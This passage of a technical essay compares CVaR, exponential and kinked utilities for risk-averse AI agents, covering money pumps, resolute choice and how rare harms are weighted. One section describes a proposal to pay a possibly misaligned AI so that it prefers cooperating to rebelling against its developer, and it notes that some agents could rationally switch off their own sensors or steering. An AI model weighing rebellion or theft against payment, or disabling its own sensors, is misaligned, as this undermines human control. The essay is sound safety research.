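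Street's equally weighted blend of the mean and CVaR, with a 2% tail, reproduces the popular preferences and is vulnerable to this pump. It values the sure million $55,000 above A, and C $195,000 above D. If the later fee is $40,000 in both cases, an agent with this objective will pay $30,000 beforehand to avoid it.

CVaR alone doesn't produce the popular preferences, so the trader needs other gambles. With α again at 0.5, the agent prefers a coin flip between 10 and Y to one between 10 and X, but prefers a coin flip between 1 and X to one between 1 and Y. The trader can therefore use two coins. If the first lands heads, the agent gets a ticket for 10 or X, and if it lands tails, a ticket for 1 or Y. The second coin decides the ticket's return. Between the two flips, the agent would pay up to 0.5 to replace X with Y after heads, or Y with X after tails. Together, these replacements leave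 the overall chances of each return unchanged, so if the fee is 0.4, the agent will pay any smaller amount before the first flip to avoid it. This pump relies only on the weaker form of dominance, which CVaR satisfies.

### When the probabilities are unknown

CVaR is calculated from known probabilities. Some agents are also cautious about probabilities they don't know, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard example, one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains an unknown mix of the two. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black.

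*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) shows how to exploit this preference. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will tell the agent only whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on red pays the same from either urn, so the agent has no reason to favour the known urn. If they differ, a bet on red from one urn is equivalent to a bet on black from the other.

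If the agent no longer prefers the known urn for a bet on red when the colours differ, it loses that preference whatever it hears. If it still prefers the known urn for red, this amounts to preferring the unknown urn for a bet on black, because the colours differ. It then loses its preference for the known urn on black whatever it hears. Either way, the agent can foresee giving up one of its present preferences, and it will pay to avoid the news.

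An agent that follows maxmin expected utility values a bet at its lowest expected return over all the probabilities it considers possible. Suppose each winning bet pays 100, the known urn is half red, and the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red. The agent then values a bet on red at 50 from the known urn and 30 from the unknown one. Once it hears whether the two balls match in colour, the chance that the ball from the known urn is red could also be anything from 30% to 70%, if the agent applies Bayes' rule to each possible mix. Both bets are then worth 30. If the agent holds the bet on the known urn and that bet carries a charge of 1, it will swap it for the other bet as soon as it hears the news. Before the news, it values the other bet 19 below the one it holds, so it will pay any amount under 19 to stay uninformed.

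Earlier arguments against ambiguity aversion assumed more than Elga and Gustafsson's does, either about the agent's preferences or about its confidence in its own later choices. Their main assumption is that an agent ignores payoffs in situations it has learned are impossible. They note that many theories that reject the sure-thing principle, including Buchak's, are compatible with this assumption. They also give a version of the argument for agents that don't look ahead. Their result doesn't add to the case against CVaR with known probabilities, but it applies to cautious agents that plan for the worst of several possible environments.

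### What expected-utility agents are spared

An expected-utility agent doesn't pay for the lock-in, because independence ensures that it prefers the same option before the flip and after heads. With an exponential utility and λ = 1, it prefers X at both points, so it declines to pay and takes X if the coin lands heads. With λ = 0.1, it prefers Y at both points, so it declines to pay and would also refuse the exchange, and the trader earns nothing from either agent.

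An agent with a kinked utility is equally safe from the money pump if the kink is fixed. With the kink at 3, the agent keeps Y after heads. With the kink at 1, it takes X and prefers having that option to not having it. The CVaR agent pays because its kink moves from 3 before the flip to 1 after heads.

Armstrong gives a more general proof that also covers agents without foresight. Suppose an agent whose preferences obey independence willingly exchanges one gamble for another before a draw. The agent must then prefer the new gamble given at least one result of the draw. If that result occurs, the agent won't trade back, so the trader can't be certain of returning the agent to its original position at a profit. Gustafsson argues that expected-utility agents with foresight avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of offers. Elga and Gustafsson point out that the case against exploitable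 preferences depends on some result of this kind, since exploitability would hardly count against an agent if every alternative were exploitable too.

This protection doesn't stop an expected-utility agent from losing money on a gamble, or to a trader who knows something it doesn't. The protection also requires the agent to apply its utility to its total return, including what it has already collected. For example, the square-root agent prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, but prefers the gamble if it also has 100. If it receives the 100 before choosing and then forgets it, it will take the sure 5. An agent that foresees this would pay 0.4 in advance to lock in the gamble. An agent with exponential utility can safely forget what it has collected, at least when rewards aren't discounted.

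## Keeping to a plan, and whether exploitability matters for artificial agents

At α = 0.5, a CVaR agent pays to lock in its ticket because its kink will move from 3 to 1 if the coin lands heads. If it left the kink at 3, it would value X at −1 and Y at 0 after heads, so it would keep Y. It could then decline the lock-in, refuse the exchange, and carry out its highest-ranked plan, which has a CVaR of 1.5, and the trader would earn nothing.

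An agent that behaves like this has to give up decision-tree separability. After heads, it can no longer get the 10 that tails would have given it, but that 10 is the only reason for a kink at 3.

### Resolute choice and risks already borne

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends this kind of agent, which he calls resolute, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent compares all its plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the pump, it plans to refuse both offers, and after heads it refuses X to keep to that plan.

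The economist Mark Machina arrives at the same behaviour by a different argument in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). He thinks separability is the wrong assumption for an agent that violates independence. Such an agent cares about the whole gamble, so a risk it has already run still matters after the result is known. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another, pointing out that their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. If past risks were irrelevant, he would be right and she would have to keep tossing, but she answers that he has already had his chance.

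Defenders of expected utility can reply that a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat handed over. That reply is harder to make for CVaR, because the outcomes are only amounts of reward. On Machina's view, a CVaR agent that has seen heads should still rank X and Y by the CVaR of the whole ticket, including the tails branch. This CVaR is 1 with X and 1.5 with Y, so the agent keeps Y.

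Counting all past risks and keeping the old kink lead to the same choice here, but they can differ when the agent meets an option it had not planned for. Suppose that after heads someone unexpectedly offers a choice between a sure 3 and an even chance of 2 or 9. With the kink at 3, the agent prefers the sure amount, which is worth 3, to the gamble, which is worth only 2 because the utility ignores everything above 3. But the gamble is better for the ticket as a whole, giving it a CVaR of 5.5 instead of 3. The kink reliably summarizes past risks only for the options the agent considered when setting it. But keeping the kink means the agent needs to store only the kink and its running total, instead of every branch that might have happened.

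### One kink for a lifetime

An agent that sets its kink at the start of its life and never moves it maximizes the expected value of one concave utility from then on, so it never has a reason to abandon its plan. If switching to X after heads raised its expected utility, planning the switch would have raised the expected utility of the whole plan, and the agent would have planned it.

Someone who watched this agent for its whole life would see no preference reversal and find no way to money-pump it. CVaR influences its behaviour only through the initial choice of utility. If it had faced only the choice between X and Y from the start, its utility would have had its kink at 1 and it would have chosen X. We can therefore see the violation of independence only by comparing the agent with how it would have acted if it had started with a different problem. The reduction again holds within one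 problem but not across problems.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and argues that none of them answers the money-pump argument. In the simplest, the agent still prefers X after heads but takes Y because it planned to. He attributes this version to David Gauthier and Buchak. He objects that an agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about, including any value it sees in keeping to plans, so if it prefers X all things considered, taking Y is a mistake.

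Gauthier argues that following the plan is still better than never having adopted it. In the ticket example, the plan has a CVaR of 1.5, while an agent without it could get at most 1.1, by paying the fee of 0.4. Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer matters once the coin has landed heads, because the alternative to following the plan is then X, which the agent prefers.

McClennen's own version avoids the conflict because adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that after heads it prefers Y. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument. If an agent has to replace its preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences were at fault, and so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option that was not in the original decision problem. This option may have a cost. If changing preferences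 costs 0.45 and the lock-in costs 0.4, the CVaR agent buys the lock-in.

On another version, adopting a plan makes it impossible to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since a person who plans to refuse an offer can still accept it. Actually removing the ability to depart from the plan is again an extra option, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before he sails past the Sirens.

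Keeping the kink at 3 is closest to McClennen's version, because the kinked utility ranks Y above X. A machine with a fixed kink is therefore an expected-utility agent whose utility someone chose by a CVaR calculation, rather than a CVaR agent that has learned to resist traders. Gustafsson could fairly count this as support for expected utility, but it need not matter to a designer who wanted a policy with the highest CVaR and has one. The point about ability is also weaker for software, because a programmer can remove an option that a person could only promise not to take. Buchak's reply to the pump was that the free ticket is not available to an agent that cannot bind its later choices, but it is available to a machine with a fixed kink.

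The same difficulty can arise for the designer, if the designer also judges by CVaR and can edit the machine during the run. After heads, the designer prefers X and moves the utility's kink to 1. A trader who foresees this can charge the designer for locking the machine's settings beforehand. A commitment to the plan therefore has to bind everyone who can change the utility.

### Three kinds of CVaR agent

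Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of applying CVaR over time, which differ in how exposed they are to pumps. In their two-stage problem, the agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or take a path that returns 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the path leads to a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The two policies compared earlier correspond to planning to gamble, which has a CVaR of 0.7 at α = 0.1, and planning to take the 0, which has a CVaR of 0. But if the agent reaches the later choice and considers it alone, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and the sure option has a CVaR of 0.

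A *fixed* agent applies α = 0.1 afresh at every step. It plans to gamble, then drops the plan when the time comes. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.7 at the start to lock in the gamble, so this is the agent the money pump exploits. It is also easy to build by accident, because distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns, makes it natural to compute each action's CVaR in every state and pick the action with the highest.

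A *precommitted* agent evaluates risk once, at the start. Gagne and Dayan describe it as adjusting α along the way so that later choices fit the original evaluation. At the later choice, α rises from 0.1 to 1 because the runs that get there are exactly the worst tenth of all runs. The agent therefore compares the gamble's mean of 0.7 with the sure 0 and gambles as planned, so it has no reason to pay for a lock-in. Keeping the utility's kink at 1 leads to the same choice, with expected utilities of −2 for the gamble and −9 for the sure 0.

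A *nested* agent uses the recursive form of CVaR. It values the later gamble at −2, so it plans from the start to take the 0, and it does. Since it never expects to depart from its plan, it declines the lock-in in the ticket example and takes X after heads.

The nested agent gives up the better plan, accepting a CVaR of 0 instead of 0.7 in Gagne and Dayan's problem and 1 instead of 1.5 with the ticket. Its caution also compounds, because at each step it considers the worst share of values that were themselves calculated from worst shares. At α = 0.5, it values ten fair coin tosses, whose winnings add up, by the single worst sequence, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

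A trader can still exploit the nested agent, because its valuations depend on when it receives news. Suppose it holds a locked ticket that pays Y on heads and 10 on tails. It values the ticket at 0 if it will hear how the coin landed and later what Y returned, but at 1.5 if it will hear only the final return. It would therefore pay any amount below 1.5 for someone to withhold the coin's result, although this leaves it poorer by the fee in every case. A designer who cares only about the return would count the fee as a loss, though we could say that this agent also cares about the timing of news.

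Gagne and Dayan also simulated the three agents on a small grid. Each agent starts in the top left corner. It earns 3 by leaving on the right, loses 2 by leaving on the left and loses 15 by falling off the bottom. Any move can make it slip downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to cause a slip. At α = 0.18, the three agents behave as follows.

| Agent | At the start | After slipping down |
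|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Heads right, towards the goal | Keeps heading right, even in the bottom row |
| Fixed | Heads right | Turns back and heads left |
| Nested | Heads left | Does not resume the attempt |

When α is much higher or lower, the agents behave more alike. Gagne and Dayan computed the precommitted policy with a method based on Chow and colleagues' algorithm, which can miss the best policy, so their policy may not be exactly optimal.

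The precommitted agent's behaviour in the bottom row shows a drawback commitment can have. If it had started there with the same α, it would have headed left, but having slipped there, it takes the more dangerous route, because these runs already belong to the worst 18% and continuing improves their average. An agent far below the kink at its target is risk-neutral, so it stops being cautious when things have gone badly. An operator who chose CVaR to avoid disasters may not expect this.

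### Refusing free information

Giving up commitment has a different cost, which appears when the agent can learn something before it chooses. Suppose it must choose between A and B, which pay according to a fair coin:

| Option | Return on heads | Return on tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0 or 3 with equal chance | 2.5 |

At α = 0.5, an agent that chooses without seeing the coin picks B, which has a CVaR of 1.25 against 1 for A. If it can look at the coin first for free, the best plan is B on heads and A on tails, with a CVaR of 1.5. A precommitted agent looks, follows this plan and gains 0.25 in CVaR. A fixed agent knows that after heads it would choose A, because A's CVaR is then 1 against 0 for B. Looking would leave it with A in both cases and a CVaR of 1, so it refuses to look and would give up as much as 0.25 to avoid seeing the coin. The nested agent refuses for the same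 reason.

Free information never makes an expected-utility agent worse off by its own standard, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected utility as aversion of information* that agents that violate independence lack this guarantee. If they judge each later choice only by what remains possible, in some situations they will prefer to choose without the information. A robot with a fixed CVaR objective could therefore have a reason to switch off one of its own sensors.

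Buchak accepts that a risk-averse agent may turn down free evidence, and she does not think this makes the agent irrational, because evidence can mislead and looking for it is itself a gamble. This may be a reasonable defense of a person who decides to stop investigating. It is less useful to a designer, because in the example the coin gives accurate information and the agent could follow the better plan. The loss comes entirely from how the agent chooses after it looks.

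### A dispute over the independence axiom

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes up these questions again. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it. The post points out that Hammond's argument for independence needs both of its requirements, and concludes that an agent can violate independence and still avoid exploitation, as long as it carries out its plans and lets possibilities that are no longer open influence its choices.

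The post's main example is ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a repeated bet raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40% with equal chance. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together leave the agent with 90% of what it had, so a typical agent loses about 5% a round. Maximizing growth amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth for bets of this kind and, the author says, expected wealth for bets that add or subtract fixed amounts. The agent's utility therefore changes with its environment, which the author takes to violate independence.

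Several commenters doubted that it does. One argued that an agent always maximizing the expected logarithm of its final wealth would make nearly the same choices, because the logarithm is almost straight when bets are small compared with wealth. The author replied that the two differ for additive bets. The commenter answered that they differ only when the bets are large, and that ignoring risk could then ruin the agent and end its growth. Another commenter observed that expected-utility agents also carry out their plans. To support the author's case, the post would need an agent whose plan conflicts with what it would choose if it decided again later. The ticket with X, Y and 10 is such a case for CVaR, so the logical point holds even if ergodicity economics illustrates it poorly.

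The author also defended Allais's choices by arguing that a large safety net makes it sensible to take more risk. A commenter pointed out that people do the opposite in Allais's example, where they play safe when the shared part of the lotteries pays a million. CVaR agents do take more risk when they have a large safety net, as the author recommends.

The author had also claimed that foresight is enough to protect an agent that violates independence, but added a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected. A commenter raised Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. The author answered that the agent does neither, because its preference is over its whole trajectory and never changes. This seems right for an agent that cares about the CVaR of its whole life. But at every choice it planned for, such an agent prefers what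 an expected-utility agent with a fixed kink in its utility function would prefer, so its example is an odd reason to abandon expected utility.

One commenter objected to resolute choice because it depends on a special "time of strategy fixing", which is obvious only in toy problems. For a trained system, that time might be the start of training, of deployment, of a working day or of a single task. The timing affects behaviour, since an agent that fixes its strategy before the coin flip keeps Y, while one that fixes it after heads takes X. If a system restarts between the flip and the choice and resets its kink, a trader can exploit it again. Exponential utility avoids this problem, at least without discounting, because the agent makes the same choices whichever starting time we use.

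### Will built systems avoid exploitation?

Gustafsson's argument is about rationality, so he needs only one possible situation in which an agent pays and gets nothing in return. People who build or regulate AI systems care instead about what the systems will do. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument that tries to connect rationality to behavior. The first premise is that an agent is exploitable if it violates any axiom of expected utility. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable, because developers will work hard to make it competent and exploitability interferes with competence. The conclusion is that such systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility, whatever goes on inside them.

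Bales argues that this fails at the first premise because nobody has an exploitability argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. This looks strange, but each penny removes a risk, so the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss. Bales also doubts that advanced systems would necessarily avoid this kind of payment.

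The gap does not help a CVaR agent, which satisfies continuity but violates independence, and Bales grants that there are exploitability arguments for independence. For CVaR, the prediction therefore depends on whether developers, or the systems themselves, would remove this exploitability.

That depends on how much the weakness harms the agent in practice. The trader in the ticket example needs to know α, control the order of the offers and find an agent that re-evaluates. A warehouse robot may never meet such a trader. But an agent can waste resources on binding itself even without a trader. If the fixed agent on the grid looked ahead, it would see that it will turn back after a slip, and it might use resources to disable its own steering. Gagne and Dayan warn that inconsistency over time can require resource-intensive commitments of this sort. If developers score complete runs by their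 CVaR, this waste lowers the score and training should tend to remove it, but nothing in the objective discourages it if they compute a CVaR separately in each state.

Competition between systems might also favour some preferences over others. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* asked whether AI agents that obey independence would come to control more resources in a free market. Another replied that the answer depends on how we measure success, because agents that maximize expected resources will do well on that measure and other agents will do well on others. Being hard to exploit is an advantage, but it doesn't determine which of many unexploitable agents would win.

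Bales adds that predicting that a system will maximize expected utility is useful only if it helps us foresee what the system will do, and he suggests that finding out the system's goals sometimes matters more. Kinked utilities illustrate this, since an agent with a kink at 1 and an agent with a kink at 3 both maximize expected utility but choose differently after heads.

### The case for exponential utility

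Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, give more weight to exploitability because they want caution that lasts. They propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources the systems themselves control. If such a system turned out to have bad goals, it might still prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. They recommend exponential utility over rank-dependent alternatives, and their running example is u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars.

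Suppose the system assigns a 50% chance to a rebellion succeeding and a 51% chance to the developer honouring a promised payment. A promise of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, however much a successful rebellion would bring. Because the system's utility can never exceed 1, a 50% chance of gaining the whole universe is worth at most 0.5, and a 51% chance of $394 is worth slightly more. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

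CVaR has no such upper bound, and which option it ranks higher in the same choice depends heavily on α. If a successful rebellion brings W and the payment is x, the CVaRs are as follows:

| α | Rebel | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02x |
| 0.6 | 0.17W | 0.18x |

If the system judges each option by its worst 40% of outcomes, it is indifferent between cooperating and rebelling, because those outcomes are failures either way. At 50%, any payment is enough to make it cooperate. At 60%, the developer would have to offer about nine-tenths of what the system could win by rebelling.

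Another advantage of exponential utility is that unrelated risks don't affect the agent's choices. Thornley and MacAskill point out that a trainer can therefore tell whether a choice shows the intended degree of caution without knowing what else the system owns or expects to receive. A fixed amount of extra wealth doesn't change a CVaR agent's choices, but an unrelated gamble can. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent holds a separate coin toss that pays 10 or nothing. The CVaR is then 1 with X and 1.5 with Y, so the agent switches from X to Y. The trainer would have to know about the coin toss to judge that choice.

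Their remaining argument is that risk aversion may not be stable, because a sophisticated system could reason its way out of it and would have a motive to do so if it were exploitable. Rank-dependent preferences create that motive, whereas exponential utility does not, because it satisfies all the axioms. Exponential utility also withstands the objection that caution makes no sense over many repetitions. At α = 0.5, a CVaR agent prefers X, a sure payment of 1, to a single gamble Y, but six independent gambles like Y have a CVaR of 6.19, while six sure payments give 6. The agent therefore declines each gamble alone but prefers all six together, and copies of it that face one gamble each might agree to gamble for the same reason. With an exponential utility and λ = 1, the six gambles together are worth only 3.87, so the agent declines them both together and singly.

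The stability argument is weaker against a CVaR objective that the designer has already converted into a utility function with a fixed kink. An agent with this utility also obeys the axioms, and its utility also has an upper bound. But because the kink is fixed, the agent's caution depends on its wealth, unlike an exponential agent's. It is risk-neutral when well below the kink and indifferent to further gains once safely above it.

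Thornley and MacAskill accept that real systems will only approximate any utility function, and that this may leave them open to exploitation. They argue that a system could not fix this by changing its preferences, because the cause is limited computation. They also grant that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise. More caution is not always safer. If the risk-aversion coefficient is raised from 0.01 to above roughly 0.07, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than wait for the 51% chance of $394. Whether training can produce the intended caution is an open question. In early experiments they cite, language models that learned to be risk-averse at low stakes remained risk-averse to a substantial but imperfect degree at astronomically high stakes.

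One of their training proposals reverses reward reshaping. The developer leaves the task reward unchanged and pays the system an amount that makes its utility linear in that reward. If scores R run from 0 to 1 and the target utility is 0.9R, the payment is −100 log(1 − 0.9R) dollars, or about $60 for a score of 0.5 and $230 for a perfect score. Payments rise faster at higher scores because each extra dollar adds less to the system's utility. A system with this utility then maximizes its expected score while remaining cautious about gambles with its own resources.

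## How penalties, concave utilities and CVaR weigh a rare harm

Designers often want a cautious agent because some harms are much worse than the matching gains are good. A penalty in the reward is enough for this, without a concave utility or CVaR. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers, and the designer considers an injury as bad as losing 10,000 deliveries. The designer can set the reward for an injury to −10,000 and leave the robot risk-neutral. It will then take a shortcut that allows one more delivery only if the shortcut raises the chance of an injury by less than 1 in 10,000.

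Disliking spread in outcomes is separate from judging how bad an injury is. If an injury is scored at −10,000, a sure loss of 10 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an injury both have an expected total loss of 10,000 over a thousand runs. A designer who only wants the lowest total harm should be indifferent between the two. An agent with a strictly concave utility prefers the sure loss, even though the −10,000 already reflects how bad an injury is.

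A larger penalty for injury changes only the choices that affect the chance of an injury, whereas a more concave utility can change any choice between uncertain returns, even one where nobody can get hurt, such as the choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. Since designers write the reward, they can decide how bad each harm is before deciding whether the agent should also avoid variable returns.

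### When CVaR is a penalty multiplied by 1/α

In the simplest case, CVaR does nothing except enlarge the penalty. Suppose a policy returns g, or g − L with probability p, where p is at most α. The worst α share of runs then contains all the harmful runs, with total probability p, and harmless runs make up the remaining α − p. The CVaR is

[p(g − L) + (α − p)g]/α = g − (p/α)L.

The mean is g − pL. So a risk-neutral agent with a penalty of L/α instead of L gives every policy of this kind the same value as a CVaR agent does. At α = 0.05, the penalty is 20 times as large. Here are two routes on which an accident costs 100:

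| Route | Earnings | Chance of accident | Mean, penalty 100 | CVaR at α = 0.05 | Mean, penalty 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1% | 9 | −10 | −10 |
| Slow | 8 | 0.1% | 7.9 | 6 | 6 |

The same reasoning covers harms of different sizes. If the return is g − H, where H is the total harm in a run, and the chance of any harm is at most α, then CVaR is g − E[H]/α. H must include everything the agent loses because of the harm. If an accident loses the robot 100 and also ends a run in which it would have earned another 7, CVaR multiplies all 107 by 20, whereas a penalty of 2,000 for the accident scales up only the 100.

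For policies of this kind, the larger penalty is a better substitute for CVaR than a kinked utility. It ranks all the policies correctly rather than only identifying the best one, and the designer doesn't need to search for a target or add a running total to the state. This is because the penalty applies directly to the harmful event, while a utility of the return would need its kink at g, which differs between policies.

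### Where the multiplier fails

If p is greater than α, harmful runs fill the whole tail, and CVaR is g − L whatever p is. At α = 0.05, cutting the chance of an accident from 90% to 10% therefore leaves CVaR unchanged, and the agent would even choose the higher chance for slightly higher earnings. With a loss of 100 from an accident, earnings of 10 and a 90% chance of an accident give a CVaR of −90, while earnings of 9.9 and a 10% chance give −90.1. In long runs, p can easily exceed α, since a 0.1% chance of an accident at each of 100 steps gives a 9.5% chance of at least one.

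The formula also requires the rest of the return to be constant. Suppose a third route returns 0 or 20 with equal probability, depending on traffic, and never causes an accident. Its CVaR is 0, so the CVaR agent prefers the slow route, which has a CVaR of 6. The agent accepts a chance of an accident to avoid harmless variation in its earnings. A risk-neutral agent with the penalty of 2,000 takes the third route, which it values at 10.

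Harmless variation in earnings can also make CVaR less sensitive to a rare harm. Suppose earnings follow a normal distribution, and add an independent 0.1% chance of losing 100. If the standard deviation of earnings is 1, the added risk lowers CVaR by about 2, as the formula predicts. If it is 1,000, the added risk lowers CVaR by only about 0.11, just above the 0.1 that a risk-neutral agent would subtract. This is because the worst 5% of runs are then mostly runs with poor earnings, and the loss of 100 is hardly more common among them than among the other runs.

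A designer can avoid both problems by applying CVaR to the harm alone and averaging the earnings as usual. If the chance of any harm is at most α, this is again exactly equivalent to using an ordinary reward with the harm multiplied by 1/α.

### A rare disaster under exponential utility

With exponential utility, the multiplier depends on the size of the loss. For a return of g, or g − L with probability p, the entropic risk measure is

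g − (1/λ) log(1 + p(exp(λL) − 1)).

The amount subtracted from g is the charge for the risk, which is the most the agent would give up to remove it. At p = 0.001, the charge is about 0.0017L when λL is 1 and 0.31L when λL is 10. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the charge is 0.02L for a loss of any size. The next table gives the charges for a 0.1% chance of losing L, with λ = 0.1.

| Loss L | Risk-neutral | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Exponential, λ = 0.1 |
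|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 31 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 4 | 131 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 931 |

The exponential agent is less cautious than the CVaR agent about losses below about 46 and far more cautious about large ones. It would accept a certain loss of 931 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000. CVaR caps the weight on a rare disaster at 1/α times its probability. Exponential utility has no such cap, so a large enough loss counts almost as if it were certain.

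Maximizing expected utility can still cap the weight given to a rare harm. If the slope of a concave utility always lies between s and S, the harm counts for at most S/s times its expected loss. The kinked utility that matches an equal blend of CVaR and the mean at α = 0.05 has slopes of 10.5 and 0.5, so the harm counts for at most 21 times its expected loss.

Whether a cap is desirable depends partly on how much the designer trusts estimates of small probabilities. With L = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, the exponential agent gives up about 23 units of reward to make the disaster ten times rarer, whether its chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 or from 1 in a million to 1 in ten million. The CVaR agent gives up 18 units for the first improvement and 0.018 for the second. Exponential utility therefore suits a designer who wants the agent to keep reducing the chance of a disaster that is already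 very unlikely. But telling one in a million from one in ten million by experience takes millions of runs, so the agent would often give up a lot of reward based on a guessed probability.

Exponential utility is also more sensitive than CVaR to mistakes about the size of the loss. If the designer puts the loss at 200 when it should be 100, the penalty under CVaR doubles, but the penalty under exponential utility more than quadruples. When the reward already reflects how bad the disaster is, a cap seems the better default. The case for exponential utility is stronger if losses compound, so that two in one run are worse than the same two in separate runs.

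### Losses with heavy tails

The lack of a cap causes the most trouble when the probability of a loss falls too slowly as the loss grows. Suppose an accident has probability 0.001, and the chance that it costs more than x is 1/x² for every x above 1. Its average cost is 2, so the CVaR charge at α = 0.05 is 0.001 × 2 / 0.05 = 0.04. The expected exponential disutility is infinite for every λ, because exp(λx) grows much faster than 1/x² shrinks. An exponential agent therefore assigns −∞ to every policy with any chance of such an accident, and can't rank a policy with a 0.1% chance above one with a 50% chance.

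CVaR needs only a finite average loss, which is a weaker condition but can also fail. If the chance of a cost above x falls only as 1/x, the average is infinite, and neither CVaR nor the mean can rank the policies.

In practice, a reward function usually has a minimum, which rules out infinite disutility. For an exponential agent, however, the charge for an accident can depend heavily on that minimum. If the designer caps costs at 100, the charge for the accident in the example is 0.03 at λ = 0.1. With a cap of 1,000, the charge is 793, although only one accident in 10,000 costs more than 100. The CVaR charge is 0.04 with either cap.

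### Shifts, rescalings and a fixed utility

The coefficient λ also depends on the unit of reward. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains AI agents to adopt a written description of their attitude to risk, which includes an exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.01 "per dollar". Recording the agent's resources in cents while keeping the coefficient at 0.01 would make the agent 100 times as risk-averse. The level α of CVaR has no unit, so it stays the same in dollars and cents.

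Every other concave utility either has the same problem or creates another. As noted earlier, adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent only if the utility is linear or exponential. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) reports that, for positive returns, multiplying the return by a constant multiplies the certainty equivalent by that constant only if the utility is a logarithm or a power, including the linear case. Only a linear utility has both properties, and it makes the agent risk-neutral.

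We can prove this with a single kind of gamble. Suppose an agent with return w faces an even chance of gaining or losing d, and write its certainty equivalent as w − kd, where k measures its caution. If the certainty equivalent shifts and scales with the return, k is the same for every w and d. A concave utility has a definite slope at almost every point, and close to such a point it is nearly a straight line. The agent is almost risk-neutral about very small gambles there, so k approaches zero as d shrinks. Since k is constant, it must be zero for every d. The agent is then risk-neutral about large even gambles too, so its utility must be a straight line.

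CVaR avoids this because its risk aversion comes from weighting outcomes by rank. In the dual theory, as Dentcheva and Ruszczyński formulate it, the value of a gamble is linear in its quantiles instead of its probabilities. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) considers valuations that combine rank weights with a curved utility. Adding the same constant to every outcome leaves their ranking of gambles unchanged only if the utility is exponential or linear. If the ranking must also stay the same when all outcomes are multiplied by a positive constant, the utility must be linear.

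A fixed change in wealth can't change a CVaR agent's choices, but an unrelated gamble can. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves that no fixed change in wealth alters an expected-utility agent's choices if and only if no independent gamble with a mean of zero does. Among rank-dependent valuations, only the entropic risk measures and the mean keep their rankings when an independent risk is added, according to *Additive consistency of risk measures*. A designer can therefore choose a cautious valuation whose rankings don't depend on the unit of reward or one whose rankings don't depend on unrelated risks, but within this family only the mean has both properties.

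### Small bets and large ones

A fixed concave utility also ties an agent's attitude to small risks to its attitude to large ones. Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) shows how strong this link is. If an expected-utility agent turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 whenever its wealth is below $300,000, then at a wealth of $290,000 it must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

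An agent that rejects the small bet values the next $110 less than the last $100. The slope of its utility therefore falls to at most 10/11 of its value over every stretch of $210. After 95 such stretches, or about $20,000, an extra dollar is worth less than 1/8,000 of what it was worth at the start. However many stretches there are, their total value is at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), or $2,310 at the initial slope, so enlarging an already huge prize adds almost nothing to its value.

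Some economists replied that no reasonable expected-utility agent would reject the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, answer by narrowing the range. If the agent rejects the bet over a range of $20,000, it won't pay even four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million. If it rejects the bet over a range of $30,000, it must also refuse a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise costs it $30,000.

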